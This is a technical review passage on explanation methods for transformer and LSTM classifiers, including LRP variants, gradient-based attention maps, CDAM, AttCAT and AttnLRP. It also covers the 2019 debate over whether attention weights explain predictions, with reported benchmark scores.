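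Restricted to the last layer, the new method still closes 80% to 87% of the gap to FinAtt, so the choice of layer is not the main fault either. Chefer and colleagues conclude that their advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. Their own table suggests that it comes mostly from relevance, since replacing the gradients with attention weights worsens the results by only 1.2 to 2.1 points.

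However, a method gains little on these tests by separating classes, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and its outline is the same whichever class the map is for.

The direct evidence that the maps are class-specific is weaker. When Chefer and colleagues made maps for the true class instead of the predicted one, their negative score rose from 54.16 to 55.04 and their positive score fell from 17.03 to 16.04, both improvements. Only misclassified images can produce this difference, because on all others the two classes are the same. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, masking the evidence for "cat" may change the prediction to "dog", which raises accuracy and so worsens the positive score. Masking the evidence for "dog" cannot correct the prediction in this way. The average gain is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the maps depend on the class.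 Grad-CAM also improved, by half a point on each test.

The other evidence comes from figures showing photographs with two objects. In these examples, only Grad-CAM and the new method give clearly different maps for the two classes, and the new method's maps cover the objects more completely. The pictures are persuasive, but they are selected examples, and Chefer and colleagues did not score the methods on a larger set of such photographs.

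### Leaving out relevance propagation

LRP is laborious to implement because every layer of the network needs its own backward rule. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, which the same three researchers published later in 2021, replaces relevance with the attention weight itself:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R .$$

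The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. Since $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, the result is the same kind of product across layers as before. The calculation requires only the attention weights and their gradients.

On the ViT-Base tests, the simpler rule scored 54.61 in negative perturbation, slightly better than the original method, and 17.32 in positive perturbation, slightly worse. With the true class, the scores were 55.67 and 16.72. The paper concludes that LRP is unnecessary, and these results support that for this model.

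Another advantage of the rule is that, in the cat and dog example, the products of attention and gradient are exactly the patches' contributions to the logit. For "cat", the cat patch gets 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and the dog patch gets 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8. Attention weights are never negative, so each product has the sign of its gradient. The rule then sets negative products to zero, so the map doesn't show what counted against "cat".

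The paper extends the rule to cross-attention and tests it on DETR, an object detector, using 5,000 photographs. The task was to recover the shapes of detected objects from the maps. Average precision was 13.1 for the simpler rule, 7.2 for the original method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. The paper made the scoring more lenient by lowering the required overlap between predicted and true shapes from 0.5 to 0.2. Raw attention beat rollout on this test, the reverse of their order on ViT-Base.

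Both methods probably correct less for mixing in earlier layers than their resemblance to rollout suggests. The paper notes that multiplying by gradients typically makes the entries of $\bar{A}$ small. If they are around 0.01, a route through one layer contributes about 0.01 and a route through two layers about 0.0001, so the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' separate maps. Multiplying every logit by ten would leave the predicted classes unchanged but make the two-layer routes count ten times as much relative to the one-layer routes.

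### Signed scores from the last layer

*Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* keeps to the last layer but allows negative scores. If $T_i$ is the normalised vector at position $i$ when it enters the last attention layer, and $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the score in a class-discriminative attention map (CDAM) is

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}} .$$

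This is gradient × input, applied to the vectors entering the last layer instead of the pixels. It would equal the position's contribution exactly if the logit were linear in these vectors.

CDAM still depends heavily on attention. In the formula that Lopardo and colleagues derived for a single attention layer, the attention weight multiplies both terms of the gradient, so a word with a weight near zero also has a gradient near zero. The CDAM paper likewise reports that patches without attention get no score in its maps. In effect, CDAM multiplies each patch's value in the FinAtt map by a signed number for the chosen class.

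The earlier comparison of class discrimination on photographs with several objects also included the simpler 2021 rule and Grad-CAM. It measured fidelity too, as the area between the curve for masking the least important pixels first and the curve for masking the most important pixels first.

| Method | Fidelity | Class discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 393 | 0 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 3 |
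| Gradient × attention across layers | 643 | 293 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 |

Smooth CDAM averages 50 maps, each computed after adding a little random noise to the vectors. On these photographs, all the methods that separate the classes well have much higher fidelity than the attention map, while partial LRP has slightly lower fidelity. Leaving out the class therefore appears to matter more here than in the ImageNet tests of Chefer and colleagues. On a random sample of ImageNet, however, gradient × attention had the highest fidelity, ahead of Smooth CDAM.

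Grad-CAM got strong results in the CDAM paper but was worse than FinAtt in the 2021 tables. The two papers applied it differently. Chefer and colleagues treated the attention weights of [CLS] as the feature maps, whereas the CDAM paper used the outputs of the last attention layer. The networks differed too, so the results do not settle how well Grad-CAM works on transformers in general.

CDAM also works without a classifier. The user averages the final [CLS] vectors of some example images and replaces the logit with the dot product of this average and a new image's [CLS] vector. With ten pictures of stripes as examples, the map highlighted the body of a zebra but not that of a cheetah.

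The paper acknowledges that CDAM explains only the last block and the classifier. CDAM takes account of the class and the value vectors, but each score still belongs to a position in the last layer. If that position stores information about the whole image, as Darcet and colleagues found for some background patches, CDAM will put the score in the same wrong place as FinAtt.

### Adding the layers together

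Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, developed a signed method for text that covers all layers. If $h^l_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $\nabla h^l_i$ is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that vector, and $\alpha^l_i$ stands for the token's attention weights, the score of the token is

$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_H\big(\alpha^l_i \cdot (\nabla h^l_i \odot h^l_i)\big).$$

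BERT classified the sentence "i do not like this movie" as negative. The word "not" received a score of 0.72 and "like" received −0.37, so the two words influenced the classification in opposite directions.

They tested the method on BERT by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the average fall was 0.528 for AttCAT, 0.421 for the original method of Chefer and colleagues and 0.298 for raw attention. The differences were smaller on SST-2, where the falls were 0.371, 0.354 and 0.331 respectively. On QQP, where the task is to detect paraphrased questions, the fall was smaller for AttCAT (0.139) than for Chefer and colleagues' method (0.145) or raw attention (0.143).

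They also measured how similarly each method ranks the words for different classes, using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On SST-2, it was 0.955 for partial LRP, 0.336 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 0.018 for AttCAT. The high value for partial LRP confirms on BERT that it hardly uses the class it is given. Qiang and colleagues treat lower values as better, but a low value does not show that a method's maps are right, because a method that shuffled the words at random for each class would also score about 0.

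Their case for adding layers instead of multiplying them is weaker than it looks. In their example, the scores shrink towards zero in the deepest layers, so multiplying the layers together erases the earlier layers' scores. But in a BERT classifier, the gradient at every final vector except that of [CLS] is zero by design, so the last layer's word scores must be zero, whatever the network has learned. The objection also applies only to a plain product of the layers' scores. Chefer and colleagues add the identity matrix before they multiply, so if the last layer's scores are all zero, its matrix is just the identity and leaves the earlier layers' scores unchanged.

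### Holding the attention weights fixed

*XAI for Transformers* starts from gradient × input and asks whether its scores add up to the logit. They do not, and the largest losses occur in layer normalisation. For the core of that step, the relevance before and after satisfies

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bracket is close to zero, so almost all the relevance disappears. The reason is that layer normalisation removes scale. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output nearly unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

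Attention heads also break the sum, because a change to a word changes both what it contributes and how much weight it gets. The remedy is to treat two quantities as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and the factor by which layer normalisation rescales its input. An attention head then becomes a linear layer, and relevance divides in proportion to contributions:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j).$$

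In the cat and dog example, this gives the dog patch −0.8 for "cat" and the cat patch 2.0, which add up to the logit of 1.2. The rules don't have to be programmed separately, because stopping the gradient at the two quantities and then computing gradient × input as usual is enough. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation function of the feed-forward part.

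The main test starts with an empty input, restores words or patches from the highest score to the lowest, and records the probability of the correct class along the way. The table shows the area under the resulting curve (higher is better) for two sets of film reviews and for handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.862 |
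| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Gradient × attention across layers | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| With fixed attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| With fixed normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| With both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Nearly all the improvement over gradient × input comes from the change in how layer normalisation is handled. Holding the attention weights fixed adds little, and on IMDB it lowers the score slightly when used alone. A method based only on attention would not have revealed the problem with layer normalisation.

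A class-specific map does not always beat last-layer attention (FinAtt), as the MNIST column shows. The model is a transformer that treats each digit as a graph of small image regions. Last-layer attention scored 0.862, about twice the score of the gradient × attention rule, and a random order scored 0.324. The paper attributes the poor results of the attention-based methods to the relevance they give to uninformative background, but this can hardly be the whole explanation, since last-layer attention did so well on the same test.

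The paper also used signed scores to look for bias. It explained the difference between the positive and negative logits of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and collected the scores of people's names. The scores of male and female names had similar distributions, but Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the classifier most strongly towards a positive prediction.

### Giving the attention weights their share

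Treating attention weights as constants leaves something out. If a word matters only because it makes [CLS] attend to a different word, a rule that holds the weights fixed gives it no credit for this. Achtibat et al. (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the attention weights as well. Write $O = AV$ for a head's output and $Z$ for the scores before softmax. With the small stabilising constant left out, AttnLRP assigns

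$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}} .$$

Half the relevance goes to the weights and half to the value vectors. This is the same division that the normalisation of Chefer and colleagues produces at a matrix product. The half that belongs to the weights continues through softmax by the rule

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big),$$

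and from there it divides equally between queries and keys. Achtibat et al. tested the method on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and report more faithful attributions than those of the alternatives.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that the equal split can give different explanations of the same function, depending on how the network is written. Take $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the third input gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the first input gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

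They found the same effect in a small attention network without softmax, trained on MNIST. Two versions that multiplied the same matrices in a different order gave the same outputs, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the two matrix products, which prevents this reordering. The result therefore shows that the equal split is somewhat arbitrary, but not that users of BERT or ViT will run into the problem.

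Their experiments on BERT are closer to practice. They removed one word at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 with the attention weights held fixed, as in *XAI for Transformers*, and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Replacing the softmax rule in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers.

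You et al. suggest two ways in which the softmax rule can go wrong. When all the scores in a row are equal, softmax still returns equal positive weights, and LRP spreads relevance over them as if they were evidence. When the scores are large but similar, the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

Removing words one at a time is an imperfect standard. In the test that removes many words in order of importance, the ranking from single removals scored 3.14 on IMDB, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the fixed-weight version. Several words in a long review may support the same verdict, so removing just one changes little. AttnLRP's low correlation on SST is a reason for doubt, but on the same dataset it scored slightly better than the fixed-weight version in the test that removes many words, with 0.83 against 0.79.

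### Newer variants

Work since 2024 has mostly revised individual steps of these methods. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* identifies important heads, masks the relevance that passes through the others, and then multiplies the layers together as Chefer and colleagues do. This addresses the equal averaging of heads, which appears to have been one of FinAtt's more harmful simplifications. However, the result now depends on how one chooses the important heads.

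*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions of LRP for transformers fail to attribute relevance to position. A ViT adds a position vector to each patch vector, so some of the relevance that reaches the input may belong to a patch's position rather than its content.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the practical complaint that led to the gradient × attention rule. Its method, DynamicLRP, runs relevance propagation on the graph of operations that software already builds to compute gradients, so it needs rules for basic operations instead of a custom version of every layer. If relevance reaches an operation before the values needed to divide that relevance are available, the program records the calculation and completes it later. DynamicLRP makes LRP easier to apply to a new architecture, but the user still has to choose how to divide relevance between the factors of a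 product such as $AV$.

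## Whether an explanation must be the only one: the debate that began in 2019

A network may reach the same prediction with very different attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights it actually uses therefore do not explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an explanation need not be the only one. The evidence in both papers comes from recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer, so only part of it carries over to BERT or ViT.

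### One attention layer on a recurrent network

The main network in both papers is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text once forwards and once backwards. It produces a vector at each word, the hidden state, which can contain information from anywhere in the text. One attention layer averages the hidden states, and a linear classifier scores the average. If $h_i$ is the hidden state at word $i$, $\alpha_i$ its attention weight, and $w$ and $b$ the classifier's parameters, then

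$$\text{score} = w\cdot\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w\cdot h_i + b).$$

The second form holds because the weights sum to 1. The bracket is the score the network would give if all its attention were on word $i$.

This network suits attention maps better than a transformer does in two respects. All the information that reaches the classifier passes through the attention weights, since the layer has no skip connection around it and no attention layer before it. It also has only one head, so there are no heads to average. But the LSTM has already mixed information from different words before the attention layer, as a transformer's earlier layers have before its last layer.

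The text classifiers also use the same learned query vector for every text, whereas the query of [CLS] in a transformer's last layer depends on the input.

### What Jain and Wallace measured

Jain and Wallace used seven two-class datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. They also used question-answering tasks from two sources, and SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

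They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One came from gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other came from leave-one-out tests, which delete one word at a time. The table gives the mean Kendall correlations for some of the datasets, with the two predicted classes separated by a slash.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing |
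|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes (no or yes, from hospital notes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

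Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs. A correlation of 0.08 means they agree on 54%, hardly more than chance. Except on SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably more than either agreed with attention.

The last column comes from a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone. Part of its advantage follows from the mathematics. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the score for word $t$ is

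$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\, w\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

If a word affects only its own vector, only the term with $s = t$ remains in the gradient, so $\alpha_t is a factor and some agreement with attention is guaranteed. In the LSTM, word $t$ also affects the vectors at other positions, and their weights enter its gradient. This argument doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, which don't hold the weights fixed, but their correlation with attention was also about 0.375 higher, on average, in the simpler network. The mixing of words across positions therefore seems to account for much of the poor agreement. For transformers this may be the most useful result in the paper, since it bears directly on whether a position still represents its own word.

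Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance, which in a two-class task is the change in one class's probability. One negative film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and its attention map suggests that "waste" was largely responsible for the prediction. The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

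Their final experiment searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac12\sum_i \alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i \beta_i\ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac12(\alpha_i+\beta_i).$$

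The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two sets of attention weights are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts in every dataset, the search came close to this maximum. In the review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the model's output at 0.01.

Attention did better on the hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions greatly, and the search found only weights close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are nearly decisive, so the prediction fails if attention misses them. They regard this case as an exception.

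### The argument from alternative weights

Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights, which highlight a different basis for it, should give a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights give almost the same prediction.
3. For those texts, the weights therefore do not explain the prediction.

The first step has a problem with texts that contain more evidence than the network needs. Suppose a review calls a film both "terrible" and "lame", and either word is enough for a negative verdict. If the network puts most of its attention on "terrible", moving that attention to "lame" doesn't change the verdict, even though "terrible" may well have been the word the network used. Jain and Wallace recognise this possibility. They would want a model to highlight all the plausible reasons, but accept that others may be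 satisfied with one sufficient reason.

That defence doesn't work for "was", which isn't a reason to dislike a film. An explanation of the result has to show how a classifier can confidently classify a review as negative from the position of such a word.

### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached these weights from the part of the network that computes attention. The attention layer and the LSTM were trained together, so weights imposed from outside do not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer's own parameters.

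The search also had a lot of freedom. A two-class prediction can be expressed as one number, while an average IMDB review has 179 words and so 179 weights to adjust. Because each review got its own search, success was hardly surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people offer attention as one explanation, possibly among others, so an alternative does not make it false.

They proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks with a bidirectional LSTM. The scores below are F1 scores for the positive class, which are high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

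#### Uniform weights

"Attention is not not Explanation" first trained the network with every word's attention weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It hardly fell on the two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The paper left these two out of its later tests, arguing that attention can't explain a task that doesn't need it. This excluded the dataset with the lowest correlations in the table above.

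However, the test shows only that another network could learn the task without attention, and a network trained with attention may still depend on it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues tested both cases on a similar LSTM in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019). On IMDB, accuracy fell by 0.8 points when the attention weights were uniform throughout training and by 6.3 points when they were made uniform only after training.

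#### Different random seeds

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values will have somewhat different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks this way to measure the normal variation. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but for notes on patients without diabetes they varied a lot from network to network. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace's search found less remarkable for that class.

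This answers one objection to attention but raises another. If networks that predict equally well give clearly different attention maps, a reader cannot treat any one map as a fact about the task, though it could still be accurate for the network that produced it.

#### Weights moved to a simpler model

The third test used a model that processes each word without information from the words around it. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it with four kinds of attention weights.

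| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple model learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The weights from the network trained to attend differently were less useful than uniform weights on both sets of film reviews. On the anemia data they did as well as the LSTM's, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to skewed data and to the weights having stayed closer to the originals.

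The weights can help another model without being faithful to the LSTM, though. The LSTM computes them after reading the whole text, so they may give the simple model information about context that it could not get by itself. Weights that pick out informative words would also help the simple model even if the LSTM had moved the information from those words into hidden states at other positions.

#### A network trained to attend differently

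For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention. If $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD is the total variation distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of how much the attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the difference. The new network has to produce its weights through its own attention layer, for every text, so it has far less freedom than a separate search for each review.

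It still largely succeeded. On IMDB, one such network's attention diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 was 0.905. On SST, attention could become very different with almost no effect on the predictions. Diabetes was harder, with F1 falling to 0.690 when the divergence reached 0.646.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but that they were right that alternatives exist. They say this should make people cautious about expecting attention to provide a single faithful account of how a network connects its inputs to its outputs.

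However, the second network has its own hidden states, which complicates the comparison. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, suggest that such a network redistributes information among them. If it learns to store the verdict at "was", a map that highlights "was" may correctly show which position it uses. So this experiment compares maps of two networks, while Jain and Wallace's search compares a network's own map with weights it would not compute. A trained network computes only one set of weights for a given text, so neither experiment gives two rival maps that one network actually produced for the same text.

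### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth and colleagues proposed that the answer depends on the task. Besides training with uniform attention weights, they shuffled the attention weights of trained LSTMs. Shuffling lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points on average across four single-text classification tasks. The losses were much larger on tasks with two texts. Accuracy fell by 41.0 points from 75.7% on SNLI, and by more than 65 points in one set of simple question-answering tasks (bAbI). Translation quality also fell sharply.

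Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference between one-text and two-text tasks to the query. With one text, a word's weight depends only on its own hidden state and a fixed vector, apart from the step that makes the weights sum to 1. They compare this to a gate, a number that controls how much of a vector passes through, and conclude that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. With two texts, the second text supplies the query, so the weights depend on both.

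Comparing attention to a gate seems a weak reason to dismiss its weights. An attention weight of zero keeps a word's vector from the classifier, just as a closed gate would, and whether that matters depends on what the vector contains.

The large losses also have a simpler cause. In the SNLI model as Vashishth and colleagues describe it, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the words in the first sentence, and the second sentence influences the prediction only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform therefore removes the second sentence's influence, and accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This proves that the weights carry essential information, but not that the most heavily weighted word is the reason for the answer.

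BERT processes two texts as one sequence, so they can exchange information in all 12 layers, not only the last. The contrast between single-text and two-text tasks therefore does not necessarily apply to BERT's FinAtt map. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, performance fell substantially even on single texts. But they shuffled the weights cumulatively across layers, which disrupts the movement of information through much of the network. The result shows that BERT needs its attention, but not how much its performance depends on the last layer's [CLS] row.

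One of their examples bears on class-specificity. In the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the words "great", "too" and "bad" received the highest weights. They report that attention in single-text tasks learns to favour words relevant to either sentiment. One would expect this if the network computes its weights before the classifier compares the two labels.

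### Why moving attention changed so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a mechanism that explains the "was" example. They used the second form of the score given earlier, in which each word has its own score and attention averages these scores. They found that most words in a text can have nearly the same score as the whole text in an ordinary LSTM.

Suppose three words have scores of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 for "negative".

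| Word | Own score | Original weight | Contribution | New weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.28 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| was | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| time | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 4.07 | 1.0 | 4.00 |

The probability of "negative" is about 98% both times. The original map also closely matches each position's contribution to the score, since the position of "waste" receives 80% of the attention and supplies 81% of the score. As described earlier, attention weights match the shares of a logit when moving attention would not change it. The map correctly shows how much each position contributes, but it is misleading about which words matter, because the hidden state at "was" contains a sentiment that the LSTM computed from the rest of the review.

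So alternative weights show a flaw in the premise that each position still represents its own word, but they do not show that the network ignored or misused its attention weights.

Tutek and Šnajder tried to repair this by changing the training. One method, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at that position:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2,$$

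where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ the strength of the penalty. Another method also trains the network to predict hidden words from their context, as BERT's pre-training does. A third adds the word's vector to its hidden state, like a skip connection, and a fourth places the two side by side.

With tying, F1 on IMDB fell only from 88.3% to 87.1%, but the network became much more sensitive to its attention weights. Shuffling them lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 before tying. On SST, the drop grew from 5.0 to 18.0 points. The scores of individual words also differed more from one another. On AG News, putting all the attention on one word would have given the predicted class an average probability of 0.887 before tying and 0.615 after it, where 0.5 is neutral.

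Tutek and Šnajder attribute the improvement to hidden states that retain more information about their own words. Their results suggest that retaining this information isn't enough. Adding the word's vector to its hidden state raised the measured information shared by the two on SST from 2.32 to 5.06, while tying raised it to only 4.87. Yet they report that adding the vector performed much like placing the vectors side by side, which left the loss from shuffling on IMDB almost unchanged at 14.0 points. The hidden state contained more information about its own word, but it still contained information about the classification from other words. Tying probably works because it also limits what a neutral word's hidden state can contain.

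That is discouraging for transformers, which have skip connections throughout. Another result is also discouraging, though Tutek and Šnajder call it far from conclusive. In ordinary LSTMs, attention weights mattered less when there were more layers before the attention step. The loss from shuffling on IMDB was 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

They acknowledge that sensitivity is not faithfulness either. A network that fails when its attention weights change depends on those weights, but the information it takes from a position may have come from another word.

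### The argument applied to transformers

Different weights can probably give the same prediction in transformers too, at least in principle. The proof by Brunner and colleagues that many rows of weights can give the same head output does not guarantee any alternatives for a review of 60 tokens, but a prediction is much easier to preserve than a head's output. BERT-base has 12 heads in its last layer, so its [CLS] rows for such a review contain 720 weights. Each row must sum to 1, which leaves 708 free numbers. Keeping the two logits the same generally leaves about 706 independent directions in which the weights can change.

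This count treats the weights as numbers that can be set freely, and it doesn't show how far they can move. As with the proof, the attention layer may be unable to produce the alternatives, which is Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection in mathematical form. A classifier with 1,000 classes also leaves less freedom than one with two if all its probabilities have to stay the same. Neither 2019 paper ran the search on the last layer of BERT or ViT. The skip connection would make success more likely there, because [CLS] may already contain enough information for the prediction before that layer.

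Other attention weights may give the same prediction, but whether they count against an attention map depends on what the map is meant to show. If it is meant to record the weights the network used, other possible weights are irrelevant. If someone says the model predicted "dog" because it attended to this patch and not that one, the claim is partly about what would have happened otherwise, so an alternative that attends elsewhere and still gives "dog" counts against it. People who overlay FinAtt on a photograph usually mean something like the second claim, so Jain and Wallace's demand is fair to them, except where the image contains more evidence than the network needs.

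Requiring every explanation to be unique would be too strict. Integrated gradients also give different maps for different starting points, and few people reject the method for that reason alone. Uniqueness also would not make a FinAtt map class-specific.

Rejecting the demand that an explanation be the only one does not strengthen the argument for FinAtt. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter's results weaken the case against attention without showing that attention explains anything. The paper's own evidence supports a narrower claim, that in LSTMs with the older, additive form of attention, hidden states with larger weights tended to share more information with the model's output. Weights from the scaled dot-product form that transformers use were a poorer guide. The paper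 also ranked hidden states, not words, so its result does not resolve the problem of mixing.

Meister and colleagues examined that problem in both LSTMs and transformers. They measured how evenly the input words influence each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). On IMDB, the average was 0.71 for the LSTM and 0.76 for the transformer. On 20 Newsgroups, it was 0.75 for the LSTM and 0.48 for the transformer, so transformers do not always mix the input words more than LSTMs do. They also tried forms of attention that can give most words a weight of exactly zero. This made the attention maps simpler, but on IMDB the maps matched measures of the words' importance less closely.

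### Where the reviews leave the dispute

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that followed the first two and found no settled answer. Many authors did not cite related work, and most tested one or two tasks of their own choice, with different networks and no common test of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods, so low agreement between attention and another method does little to show which is wrong. This undermines the one experiment that both sides had accepted in 2019.

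The review also describes an objection to the whole framework from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that one cannot isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network, so weights alone can never be a causal explanation. This is a reasonable warning about a single layer's weights, but researchers can still change the weights and observe the effect if they attribute that effect to the whole altered network.

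In their review, Bibal and colleagues see promise in effective attention and in training attention to match the words that people mark. Such training would make attention maps more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, though some studies report that it also improves accuracy. The review also reports that Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to produce misleading attention maps.

Reviewers had still not agreed by 2026. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the debate that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights, and they describe Wiegreffe and Pinter as treating attention as one plausible hypothesis. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that earlier studies largely used encoder models for classification, leaving text-generating models less explored.

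Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the debate as closer to settled. They see attention as a partial but valuable signal, which researchers should use to form hypotheses and then test them by intervening in the network. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that such intervention is necessary, but the 2019 paper does not argue this.

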